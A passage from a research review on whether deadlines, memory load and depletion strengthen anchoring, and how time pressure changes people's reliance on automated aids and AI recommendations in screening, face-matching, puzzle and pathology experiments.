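In the first experiment, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a figure set at either half or double the true length. Half the participants had two minutes for 30 rivers, less than the fastest person in a pilot study had needed, and the researchers analysed only the first six rivers, which nearly everyone could reach. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after high figures than after low ones, a very large anchoring effect. The effect was 1,629 km with a time limit and 1,507 km without one, a difference well within chance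 (d = 0.09, the difference between the groups in standard deviations).

The median time in this experiment was 124 seconds with the time limit and 266 without. People with the limit agreed far more with "I felt time pressure" (d = 1.53), but they were no more likely to agree with "I hurried up", the researchers' main check. Most of them completed only 12 to 17 of the 30 rivers, spending 7 to 10 seconds on each, while people without a limit spent about 9. Many people with the limit seem to have felt pressed for time, worked at a normal pace and left the remaining rivers blank. If so, they had as much time for the first six rivers as anyone else, and the experiment provides little evidence about hurried estimates.

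A second experiment, with 290 people, controlled the time for each answer. Participants had 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds to judge the distance between pairs of European cities by clicking on a line that ran from 0 to 1,300 km, on which a red triangle marked the anchor. The anchoring effect reversed. For two pairs of cities that were both 411 km apart, people with 4 seconds gave an average estimate of 619 km with a low anchor and 415 km with a high anchor. They seem to have overshot when moving away from the triangle. The 4-second and 22-second conditions did not differ (d = −0.045), but participants could click only in the last 2 seconds of every trial, so they may have felt similarly rushed in all conditions.

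The third experiment had the best design but the fewest participants, 60 of a planned 100. They saw a grid of the letters b and d for 2 seconds, then chose which of two numbers was the correct count of b's. Half the trials began with a hint such as "There are more than 15", and on those trials the wrong option was on the same side of the true count as the hint. Participants had one second to answer on half the trials, after which the screen turned red with a message to go faster. Because only half the trials had a hint, the researchers could separate a stronger effect of the hint under time pressure from worse performance overall.

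They found neither an anchoring effect (p = .36) nor an interaction with time (p = .10). The averages were in the expected direction, but mostly because the time limit raised accuracy by 0.26 standard deviations among people without a hint, while lowering it by only 0.12 among people with one. No theory in the previous section predicts that a deadline improves unaided counting, so this pattern is probably noise.

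The last experiment used classic questions, such as the height of the tallest redwood and the top speed of a house cat. Each of the 368 participants saw for 5 seconds an answer that supposedly came from another participant, and half of them then had 7 seconds to reply. The time limit did make people answer faster here. Those with a limit took 4.2 seconds on average, and the others took 9.9. The anchoring effect was large and accounted for a quarter of the variation, but it was not significantly larger under the limit (p = .47).

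Because the anchor looked like another person's answer, the task resembled advice-taking, in which people usually stay too close to their own opinion. Röseler and colleagues suggest that this tendency may not depend on time. The result could also reflect their decision to exclude 52 people who had failed to answer at least one question within 7 seconds, presumably those the deadline affected most.

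Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and the size of the anchoring effect was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086). The estimate looks precise and close to zero, but two of the experiments produced no ordinary anchoring effect for a deadline to amplify. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the river questions, where the deadline may not have speeded up the answers that counted, and from the redwood questions. Röseler and colleagues also mention an unpublished bachelor's thesis in which time pressure made no difference.

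### Letters and digits to remember

Epley and Gilovich's 2006 experiments are the usual evidence that memory load increases anchoring. Remembering eight letters made people adjust less from anchors they had thought of themselves, but made no difference with anchors the experimenter supplied. Even taken at face value, then, the original finding gives no reason to expect that load increases anchoring in an official whose suggestions come from other people.

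Langeborg and Eriksson (2016) also tested supplied anchors in *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, using a more conventional measure. They had 144 students at the University of Gävle in Sweden answer general knowledge questions, guess the ages of men in photographs and estimate how many beads, nails or other objects were in glass containers. The anchors were 30% above or below the true value. Before half of the items, the students had 7 seconds to memorise eight consonants, which they had to report after giving their estimate.

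Dividing each estimate by the true value makes the three tasks comparable. For general knowledge, the average ratio was 1.17 after a high anchor and 0.74 after a low one. The corresponding ratios were 1.10 and 0.93 for ages, and 0.80 and 0.60 for quantities. Having to remember consonants did not change the size of the anchoring effect in any task, but it lowered estimates of quantities overall, from 0.73 to 0.68 of the true number. It had no such influence on the other two tasks, and the article gives no figures for how many letters the students remembered, so the load may have been light there.

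Langeborg and Eriksson concluded that anchoring is mostly automatic, and so load does not disturb it. Another possibility is that a number 30% away from the truth may already seem plausible to a student who has only a vague idea of the answer. In the stepwise account, someone who finds the starting number plausible stops adjusting immediately, so a load that shortens the process would change nothing. Anchors that are clearly wrong, like those in the arithmetic experiments, require more adjustment, which load and deadlines can cut short.

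The students also anchored as much on numbers they believed to be random as on numbers they believed came from an expert. This counts against the idea that people weigh a number by how informative it is, but earlier researchers have found the opposite, and Langeborg and Eriksson call the evidence inconclusive.

Economists have used digits instead of letters as the memory load. Deck and Jahedi (2015) paid University of Arkansas students to do a series of tasks while remembering either one digit or eight, and reported that the heavier load made people more susceptible to anchoring. Ball, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, repeated the experiment at Virginia Tech with the original software and analysed data from 198 of the 218 people they recruited.

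In the anchoring task, participants picked any number between 20 and 80, and it stayed on the screen while they had 10 seconds to count the S's in a grid of 100 S's and 5's. They earned $12 if they came within five of the right count and $22 for remembering the digits. Memory load reduced the share of correct multiplications from 74% to 59% and the share of counts within five of the truth from 40% to 32%.

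The chosen number affected the counts, but load did not significantly increase its effect. In the Virginia sample, people who picked a number 10 higher counted about 0.9 more S's with one digit in memory and 1.5 more with eight. The difference of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.43, which gives a p-value of about .15. Ball and colleagues also reanalysed the Arkansas data and found a weaker version of the same pattern, with 0.7 more S's under low load and 1.0 more under high load. The standard error of that difference was 0.5, so the original experiment did not establish that load increases anchoring either. Testing the two load conditions separately may give a significant anchoring effect only with eight digits, but that would not show that the effects differ.

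The two estimates point in the same direction, and it's reasonable to combine them. Weighting each by its precision gives an extra 0.5 S's under high load for every 10 points on the anchor, with a standard error of about 0.33, on top of 0.8 under low load. That would make the anchoring effect about 60% larger, but the data are also consistent with load having no effect.

Another problem with using digit memorisation to create pressure is that many participants may have given up on the number and concentrated on the counting. They recalled the eight digits correctly in only 36% of trials at Virginia Tech, compared with 43% at Arkansas. Ball and colleagues suspect that people choose how to divide their attention and that students at different universities choose differently. This is to be expected under Hockey's account of compensation when two tasks compete and each carries a reward.

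*Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024) challenges Epley and Gilovich's finding most directly. Its three replications, with 657 people in total, reliably produced the anchoring effect. The effect did not depend on memory load, on how much a person enjoys thinking, or on a warning about the bias, regardless of whether people had thought of the anchor themselves or received it from the experimenter.

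### Worn-out self-control

A person can also have the time and memory to think but lack the will. Psychologists call one such state *ego depletion*, in which earlier effort, such as suppressing emotions or making many decisions, leaves people with less self-control and a preference for easy thinking. Several theories imply that ego depletion should increase anchoring, since moving away from a number takes effort.

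In 2017 Banker and colleagues found a hint of this in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with a stranger. Players whose self-control the experimenters had strained tended to leave the money where it was. They kept more if the money started with them and took less if it started with the stranger. Banker and colleagues called this a sticky anchor. But fairness, guilt and the wish to look good also affect how people divide money, and they may not affect whether an official leaves a draft unchanged.

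Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2020), in *Does ego depletion reduce judgment adjustment*, used ordinary estimation questions with no other player. Their study was a registered report, meaning that the journal's editors judged the methods before anyone knew the results. The final sample of 650 German click workers gave estimates before and after a procedure meant to deplete their self-control. Checks suggested that the procedure had a large effect on how people felt or performed, but it did not increase the effect of the anchors, whether participants generated them or the researchers supplied them.

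Researchers dispute whether ego depletion exists. A large replication attempt failed in 2016, and a later one across many laboratories found only a small effect. A null result for anchoring cannot settle that question, but it removes one of the few reasons to expect bare numbers to influence tired people more. The session took about 20 minutes, far less than a day of hearings.

### What separates the positive results from the null ones

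| Experiment | Pressure | People analysed | Larger anchoring effect under pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Windschitl, easier sums | 4 or 15 seconds to see the sum | 72 | Marginally (p = .07) |
| Smith and Windschitl, harder sums | 5 or 15 seconds to see the sum | 32 | Yes (p = .02) |
| Lieder and colleagues, buses | Lost points for each second | 24 | Yes |
| Röseler and colleagues, rivers | 2 minutes for 30 estimates | 180 | No |
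| Röseler and colleagues, redwoods and cats | 7 seconds per answer | 368 | No |
| Langeborg and Eriksson | Eight consonants to remember | 144 | No |
| Ball and colleagues | Eight digits to remember instead of one | 198 | Not significantly (p about .15) |
| Röseler, Bögler and colleagues | Memory load, among other conditions | 657 in three studies | No |
| Röseler, Schütz and colleagues | Depleted self-control | 650 | No |

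The positive results come from the three smallest samples. Small studies produce more extreme results by chance, in both directions, and authors and journals are more likely to publish the striking ones. Preregistration guards against this because researchers commit to one analysis and usually report the result, whatever it is. For example, the finding that hidden numbers worked only under time pressure did not survive a stricter test. Sample size and preregistration are therefore the first reason to trust the lower half of the table more than the upper half.

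The kind of task may also matter. More time helps a person add three numbers, but it doesn't help her know the length of a Brazilian river if she never learned it, so a deadline on that question takes away nothing that would have protected her from the anchor. More time also helps in the bus task, where a person can study the timetable, and in the counting task, where she can count more of the S's. The bus task showed a clear effect, and the estimates in the counting task leaned the same way, but not significantly. The pattern suggests that pressure amplifies anchoring only when it keeps people from working out the answer. But it rests on few experiments, and the researchers did not set out to compare tasks in this respect.

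Rewards are a less convincing explanation. Lieder and colleagues paid for accuracy and speed and found an effect, but Smith and Windschitl also found one among students who took part for course credit, and Ball and colleagues paid well and found none. Putting a price on time may make people care about speed, which asking them to hurry often fails to do.

The strength of the pressure also varied more than the labels suggest. In the arithmetic experiments it nearly eliminated correct answers. In the river experiment it probably changed little except how many questions people reached. The redwood result is the hardest to explain by weak pressure, because the limit cut response times by more than half and the anchoring effect stayed about the same. If a deadline doesn't make unaided answers worse, the experiment should not count for much either way, but most researchers had no group without an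 anchor and could not check this.

Anchoring is hard to measure in individuals. When Röseler and colleagues compared how strongly the same person reacted to different city distances, the average correlation was only 0.1. A score that combines three such answers has a reliability of about 0.25, so three quarters of the differences between people's scores are noise. Röseler, Schütz and colleagues likewise found that a person who reacts strongly to one anchor is hardly more likely to react strongly to the next. This noise doesn't cast doubt on the average anchoring effect, because it cancels out across many people, but it makes changes in the effect hard to detect.

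### How much amplification the null results leave room for

In the river experiment, the anchoring effect was 1,507 km without a time limit, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1,300 km. If a real deadline increased the effect by a tenth, or 150 km, the researchers would have needed roughly 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and they had about 90. The upper end of their confidence interval for the effect of time pressure (d = 0.38) corresponds to about 500 km, so the data are compatible with an anchoring effect a third larger under time pressure.

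The redwood experiment had more people but a less sensitive design, because each person saw only high or only low anchors. The researchers had a good chance of detecting an interaction only if the deadline made the anchoring effect at least about 70% larger. Their failure to find one is therefore evidence against a large change in the effect, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

Pooling the experiments gives a tighter limit on how much the anchoring effect could increase. The upper limit of the combined estimate is a correlation of 0.086, which would mean an increase of about 15% if it applied to the river task. If the pooled estimate is right, any increase is therefore small. But it averages over experiments that had no anchoring effect to increase, and one in which the deadline may not have hurried the answers that counted, so the true limit is probably higher than 15%.

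The general claim that pressure strengthens anchoring has weak support when the anchor carries no information. People anchor strongly with or without a deadline, and several large tests of memory load and depletion have found no change. An official who sees an irrelevant figure on a form is probably about as biased at nine in the morning as at the end of a rushed afternoon, as long as she would have been guessing either way. If a deadline stops her from working out the answer from the file, the arithmetic experiments give some reason to expect that the figure will influence her more. A preregistered replication of those experiments with several hundred people and a no-anchor control group would test this.

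## Deadlines and automated detection aids

The numbers in the last section carried no information about the right answer, but an airport scanner that flags a suitcase is usually right, so a hurried screener may be right to trust it. Researchers have tested this with the simplest kind of automated advice, a signal that a target is or isn't there. People have a few seconds to accept or overrule it.

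Detection tasks suit experiments because every answer is right or wrong and experimenters can choose how often the aid errs. Experimenters can then compare the performance of the person alone, the aid alone and the two together. The aid's false alarms can lead people into commission errors, and its misses can lead them into omission errors.

### Finding targets from a drone

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people search for targets in a simulated drone task with an aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People under time pressure depended on the aid more than people who had time to evaluate its recommendations. This greater dependence improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when the aid was unreliable.

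Another 2009 paper, by Rice and Keller, compared people's performance with that of the aid alone. According to the summary in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone, while those under time pressure tended to comply with the aid and matched or beat its performance. Based on such results, Rice and colleagues saw time pressure as a possible way to get people to use good aids more.

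The 2013 study then varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy, presumably because people can find them without help and gain little from following a machine.

### One habit, two aids

An example with invented figures shows why the same change in behaviour can help or harm. Suppose a screener judges 85% of bags correctly on her own when she has time, and 75% under a deadline. A loss of this kind is normal. Time pressure makes people trade accuracy for speed across many kinds of visual search, as the 2026 eye-tracking study *Time pressure and reward value’s influence on visual search performance and behavior* notes in its review of earlier work. For some bags she copies the aid's answer, and for the rest she uses her own judgment, so that

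accuracy = share copied × aid's accuracy + (1 − share copied) × own accuracy

She copies 20% of the time without a deadline and 50% with one.

| | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline, copies 20% | 86% | 80% |
| Deadline, still copies 20% | 78% | 72% |
| Deadline, copies 50% | 82.5% | 67.5% |

Under the deadline, the extra copying recovers part of her lost accuracy if she has the better aid and lowers her accuracy further if she has the worse one. The size of the change is the increase in copying (30 points) multiplied by the gap between the aid's accuracy and her own under the deadline, which is 15 points in either direction. An aid that is right 80% of the time would be worth copying under the deadline but not when she has time.

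Even with the better aid, she accepts more of its mistakes when she copies more often. The aid gives about 20 wrong answers over 200 bags. If she judges those bags as well as any others, she accepts 8 of the 20 when she copies 20% of the time and 12 or 13 when she copies 50%. Her overreliance rate rises from 40% to 62.5%, while the number of bags she gets right rises from 156 to 165. An experimenter who reported only overall accuracy would call this an improvement, but she has become worse at her job if her employer put her there to catch the aid's errors.

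The formula also shows why a person using an aid often does worse than the aid alone. If she copies its answers without regard to which are wrong, her accuracy falls between her unaided accuracy and the aid's. To beat a good aid, she has to overrule it mainly when it is wrong, and most people in the experiments that follow could not do this.

### Advice before or after the inspection

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Some participants worked alone, while others had an aid of high or low reliability. The aid's advice appeared before the inspection in the first experiment and after it in the second, where people then made their final decision.

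When the advice came first, the shorter limit reduced performance whether or not people had an aid. When the advice came second, the shorter limit hurt only people who worked alone. Neither experiment found that time pressure improved performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. They also agreed with many incorrect recommendations, according to Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*.

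One plausible reason for the difference is that a person who gets the advice second already knows how much of the image she has searched. She can defer to the aid on bags she didn't finish and keep her own answer on those she did. Someone who gets the advice first has to decide how carefully to look before she knows how hard the bag will be. Researchers have also studied the order of advice in judgment tasks, where people receive a recommendation instead of an alarm.

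Rice and Keller found that time pressure could improve performance, but this may have depended on how severe the pressure was. A later paper from Rieger and Manzey's group suggests that the earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. By the formula, if the deadline is so short that the screener's own accuracy drops to 55% and she copies the 90%-accurate aid on 95% of the bags, she gets 88% right. That is more than the 86% she managed with no deadline and the 82.5% she gets under the milder deadline in the table. Performance could therefore fall and then recover as the deadline gets shorter, but by then the person would be contributing almost nothing.

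### How much of the image people looked at

That later paper, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), measured verification directly by recording how much of each image people uncovered before answering. In the experiment, 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Each image appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey, except for a small window, about 6% of the picture, that the participant moved with the mouse. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. In half of the trials, a red or green signal before the image showed an aid's verdict, which was right 85% of the time. In every 60 bags, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon.

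People with 10 seconds got 90.4% of the bags right, and people with 5 seconds got 83.7%. Most of the extra errors were missed weapons. Accuracy was 86.3% with the aid and 88.3% without it, so the aid didn't help. The time limit did not significantly change the aid's effect on any measure, including how much of the image people uncovered, so these results don't support the claim that pressure increases reliance.

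People uncovered 27% of the image when there was a weapon and 47% when there wasn't, because they could stop once they found a weapon but had to look everywhere to rule one out. Both the shorter deadline and the aid made people stop sooner on bags without a weapon. The gap between bags with and without a weapon was 22.7 percentage points with 10 seconds and 16.8 with 5, and it was 22.0 points without the aid and 18.0 with it. The aid therefore reduced checking, but there was no significant evidence that it did so more when people had less time.

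The errors also give little evidence that people relied more on the aid under the 5-second limit. Because the aid's mistakes were nearly all false alarms, copying it more should have led people to call more bags dangerous, but they called fewer dangerous. Part of that drop may have occurred because the experiment counted a missed deadline as "no threat".

Rieger and colleagues point out that it made sense for people not to depend much on this aid, because they did better without it. This is less clear for the 5-second group, who would have scored 85% by copying every answer, slightly more than the 83.7% they achieved. They fell further short of the aid in *sensitivity*, which measures how well someone distinguishes bags with weapons from bags without, regardless of how readily they report a weapon. The 10-second group scored 2.81, the aid alone 2.59 and the 5-second group 1.96. On both measures,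 the shorter deadline lowered people's performance from above the aid's to below it, but they did not rely on the aid more.

People with 5 seconds did rely more on a different shortcut, which was what they had learned about where weapons usually were. In 70% of the bags that held a weapon, it was in the same quarter of the image. People with 5 seconds were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter, while people with 10 seconds were equally accurate wherever it was.

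People with 5 seconds also showed signs of the extra effort that Hockey's theory predicts. They uncovered the image about 30% faster than people with 10 seconds. On trials without the aid, their average frustration rating was 12.0, compared with 6.1 for the 10-second group. Their accuracy still fell, so the effort did not fully protect the main task.

The experiment is a limited test of reliance. With about 20 people in each group, it could detect only a large difference between groups in the aid's effect. Each person saw just two weapons that the aid had missed, far too few to show whether hurried people also miss the weapons an aid misses. Participants also had no other task, unlike operators who monitor several displays at once.

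### Less searching with a better aid

A more reliable aid produced a different pattern. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2024) asked people to find target letters in a simulated medical image, alone or with a highly reliable aid. They again used the mouse to track how much people searched. Time pressure changed from trial to trial in the first experiment and from block to block in the second.

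In both experiments, time pressure reduced the sensitivity of people who worked alone but had no negative effect on people with the aid. People searched less under time pressure and less with the aid, which Rieger and Manzey take as evidence that they followed the aid without checking thoroughly. Even so, people with the aid always did worse than the aid alone.

Stable performance under a deadline can be a sign that the person is checking the aid less. Sensitivity is calculated across all the images, whether the aid was right or wrong about them, so when the aid is nearly always right, a person who stops checking can still score well while missing more of its rare errors. Detecting this requires counting the missed errors separately.

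### Faces on screen for two seconds

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) recruited 129 people online and showed them pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants first judged alone whether both photographs showed the same person, then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer with no time limit. The instructions truthfully stated that the system was right in 92.3% of cases.

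The reported averages imply that unaided answers were about 63% correct after 2 seconds and 68% after 10. Final answers, given with the system's help, were 77.6% and 79.8% correct. The help therefore raised accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points at 2 seconds and about 12 at 10, a significant difference, and final accuracy hardly depended on the time limit. This agrees with Rieger and Manzey's finding for advice that follows the person's own inspection.

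People changed their decision in 17.7% of the 2-second trials and 14.8% of the 10-second trials. Hua and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the system when time is shorter, but they also note that people who are wrong more often will disagree with a good system more often, and so have more occasions to switch. A rough calculation from their figures, assuming that unaided accuracy was the same whether the system was right or wrong, suggests that people disagreed with the system in about 39% of the 2-second trials and 35% of the 10-second trials, and switched to its answer in about 45% and 42% of those disagreements. By this estimate, more than half of the rise in switching came from more frequent disagreement, and people's willingness to defer changed little.

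When the system was wrong, its advice lowered accuracy relative to people's unaided answers by 44% with a 2-second limit, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10. The larger drops at the shorter limits fit the concern that hurried people let more errors through, but the interaction was not significant (p = .29). The system made only two errors at each time limit, so a single answer could move a participant's score from 50% to 0 or 100%. With so few errors, the experiment is also only weak evidence against the idea that time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice.

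People switched to the system's answer more often when they were less sure of their own. When they had called their first answer a guess, they switched in 30% of the trials where the system was right and 33% of those where it was wrong. When they had called it definite, they switched in 6.7% of both. They seem to have used the system when they were unsure, with little ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Even their "definite" first answers were right only 74% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the system. They would have been more accurate had they always deferred to it, although they would also have accepted all its errors.

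Hua and colleagues had preregistered and run an earlier version with easier faces. Its results were in the same direction but not statistically significant, perhaps because participants were already so accurate alone that the system could not help them much.

### Showing the aid's reasoning

If hurried people can't tell good advice from bad, it might help to show them what the advice is based on. Researchers call this *transparency*. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested it with people who assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's proposal. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a later version of the task, in which a map shows a search area and two vehicles with their projected routes, and the participant chooses the better vehicle for each of 150 missions.

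Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. Salatino and colleagues specify that these participants detected fewer of the aid's errors, which is the clearest evidence in these experiments that hurried people catch fewer wrong suggestions. But participants always had a proposal to accept or reject, so we can't tell whether they depended more on the aid or thought less well about the vehicles.

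More information about the aid's reasoning made people more accurate and increased their trust in the aid, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter time limit. Tatasciore and Loft concluded that time pressure can affect how people process the explanation.

This is a little surprising, because explanations don't have to slow people down. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which did not test deadlines, people with more information about the aid's reasoning made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. But even if an explanation makes checks easier, a person with a shorter deadline may not have time for all the checks she would have made in 25 seconds. Transparency would then raise accuracy at both time limits without closing the gap between them.

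Salatino and colleagues' own experiment measured how often people chose to attack, which accuracy scores miss. They asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators and decide whether to attack, with 4 or 15 seconds per scenario. In some blocks, an AI recommendation appeared after participants had reviewed the details. The only significant effect they report on the share of attacks came from the type of scenario. This result is weak evidence about reliance, because they did not analyse how often participants followed the AI. If it recommended attacking in some scenarios and holding back in others, participants could have followed it more closely without changing the overall share of attacks.

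Participants felt slightly less responsible for the decision when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and at 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4 seconds. If these shifts carry over to real work, a person who feels less responsible for a wrong decision has less reason to spend time checking it.

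## Deadlines and AI recommendations

Luggage screeners and drone operators accept or overrule a signal within seconds. A referee with a drafted ruling can also read the statute it cites, change a paragraph, or discard the draft and write her own. Researchers have tested time pressure on this kind of work too, using logic puzzles, tissue images, hotel reviews and a town's dispute over polluted water. The results are mixed, partly, it seems, because some people saw the AI's answer before forming their own and others saw it afterwards.

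### Alien patients against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues used logic puzzles in which participants prescribed medicine to aliens, and the best medicine was the one that treated the most symptoms. Some participants worked alone. Some saw the AI's recommendation together with the case. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. For the rest, the arrangement varied randomly among these from puzzle to puzzle. Each recommendation came with a reason, an intermediate symptom that participants could check against the rules.

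The first experiment had 159 participants and four five-minute shifts, with timers on the screen in every other shift. Among people who saw the advice first, the overreliance rate was 51% without timers and 56% with them, but the difference was not significant (p = .13). The rate was also higher with timers among people who got the advice second (37% without and 42% with) and among those who got the mixture (59% and 65%).

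People who had worked a timed shift behaved much the same in later untimed shifts. This blurred the comparison, because those later shifts no longer showed how people would work without pressure. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that people learned to do the puzzles quickly and kept the habit even when it made them less accurate. That fits Lieder and colleagues' assumption that people don't decide anew how much to think about each case, although a few five-minute shifts are weak evidence for it.

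In their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute block, either with timers throughout or with none.

| | Accuracy without timers | Accuracy with timers | Seconds per puzzle without timers | Seconds per puzzle with timers | Overreliance without timers | Overreliance with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
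| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice second | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

This time the timers clearly raised overreliance among people who saw the advice first, from 41% to 59% (p = .008). Without timers, the groups with advice did not differ significantly in speed, accuracy or overreliance. With timers, people who saw the advice first worked faster than the others and accepted more faulty recommendations. The untimed figures also support the suspicion about the first experiment. Without timers, people who saw the advice first spent 76 seconds on a puzzle in this experiment, compared with 48 seconds in the first, and their overreliance was 41%, compared with 51%.

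In terms of marks, relying more on the AI was a sensible response to the timers. Hurried people without advice got 51% of the marks, the AI alone would have got 70%, and hurried people who saw its advice first got 74%. The advantage of seeing advice first over having none grew from 11 points without timers to 23 with them. Hurried people who saw the advice first also earned about 1.1 marks a minute, compared with 0.8 for those who saw it second, so an office that wants to clear a queue would show the advice first. But if the office employs people to catch the AI's mistakes, the timers were harmful, because participants rejected 59% of the faulty recommendations without them and 41% with them.

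Many of the extra recommendations that people accepted under time pressure may have been for medicines that worked but were not the best. It was easy to check that these medicines worked, and people lost only half a mark for accepting one. The recommendation was faulty in 40% of the puzzles, so a rise of 18 points in overreliance affects about 7 puzzles in 100. That would lower scores by about 4 marks in 100 if the extra acceptances were all of inferior medicines, and by about 7 if they were all of wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 3 points, which is closer to the first estimate. These figures are too rough to be conclusive, but they suggest that hurried people were often accepting an answer that was good enough.

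It's also unclear how much of the rise is amplification. The timers lowered accuracy by 15 points among people without advice, so some hurried participants may have reached the AI's faulty answer on their own. To separate these cases from amplification, one would need to know how often people without advice chose the medicine the AI would have recommended. The groups without advice were also small, with about 20 people each, compared with about 46 in each of the others.

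### Answering before seeing the advice

Under the timers, people who saw the AI's recommendation after working out their own answer had a lower overreliance rate than people who saw it first (44% against 59%, p = .04), but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. They may have relied on the AI less because copying it saved them little time once they had worked through the rules, a step that people who saw the recommendation first could skip. They may also have been reluctant to give up their own answer.

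A referee who decides each case before opening the tool's draft can also recheck the cases where she and the draft disagree, a list she would not have if she read the drafts first. Suppose she decides 100 cases as grant or refuse, 10 of the drafts are wrong, and she is right 80% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the tool's. She will disagree with 26 drafts, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones, so she can find most of the tool's errors by reopening those 26 files.

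A deadline makes this list less useful. If it lowers her own accuracy to 70%, she will disagree with 34 drafts, and only 7 of those will be wrong. She has more files to reopen, and each is less likely to contain a mistake by the tool (21% instead of 31%). Accepting the tool's draft without reopening the file becomes more tempting, and it is right more often than before, but it catches none of the tool's errors. So even people who have already answered may rely more on the advice when hurried, as the rise from 36% to 44% in the table suggests.

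This rise was 10 points smaller than the one among people who saw the advice first. The margin of error on that difference, calculated from the table's standard errors, is about 17 points either way, so it could easily be chance. Answering first was associated with less overreliance under pressure, but the experiment doesn't show that it made people less sensitive to pressure.

Answering first may also suit some people better than others. Overreliance in the first ten minutes of the experiment predicted overreliance in the last ten, so Swaroop and colleagues split participants into those who followed faulty advice more and those who followed it less. They compared the two halves among hurried people in the mixture group, who sometimes saw the advice before answering and sometimes after. On hard puzzles, those who followed faulty advice more scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when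 it came second. The others were about as accurate either way and faster with the advice first. This was an exploratory analysis with about 23 people in each half, so the result needs another experiment before workplaces act on it.

Asking for an answer first takes time, and Swaroop and colleagues note that experts who have put effort into their own decision may also pay less attention to the recommendation, even when it is right. The same reluctance may explain a result that contradicts the usual expectation about deadlines.

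### Time to think again

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had participants do spatial reasoning and counting tasks, answering first alone and again after seeing an AI's suggestion. They separately varied the time allowed for each answer. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final answer, though they tended to stay with their first answers.

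So a deadline on the final decision reduced reliance. This makes sense if people who run short of time keep whatever answer they already have. Someone who has already answered needs time to consider the suggestion and change her mind. An official who opens a file with a draft on top instead needs time to find a reason to depart from the draft, so a deadline would lead her to keep it. In the adjustment account of anchoring, too, people with little time stay close to where they started, whether that is someone else's number or their own.

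In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, the time limit applied only to the first look, and hurried people did not become less reliant on the advice. This loosely fits this explanation. By contrast, hurried people in the alien experiment who got their advice second relied on it slightly more, even though the recommended time for reconsidering was only 20 seconds. But they were reconsidering a decision they had already rushed, and they could take longer than the recommended time.

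Rastogi and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of giving people more time in *Deciding fast and slow*. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, the extra time reduced anchoring on the AI's output, and people's predictions came closer to their own knowledge. Haduong and Smith, whose own experiment is described below, say the extra time was a delay before the advice appeared. If so, it would have worked partly by letting people form a view first, and the result would be weaker evidence about deadlines in general.

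Extra time doesn't always help people catch errors. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Levy and colleagues in which people annotating clinical text spent longer on the cases where the AI was wrong but were still less accurate on them. The extra time suggests that they noticed something was off but couldn't always work out the right answer.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

The participants in the studies described so far were mostly lay people doing unfamiliar tasks. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, nearly all of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can mislead if the sample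 contains too little tumour DNA. Pathologists usually judge it by eye, and their estimates vary a good deal.

Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown, which was the average time per image of the fastest person in a pilot test. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but the expert could still enter an answer. The AI was a real cell detector that the researchers had trained on one set of images and applied to others. It was very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest.

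The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it (p < .01). Rosbach and colleagues concluded that reliance may increase under time stress. It is unclear how much of this rise was a mistake.

Part of it may come from the way the researchers measured weight. Their score was

weight = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

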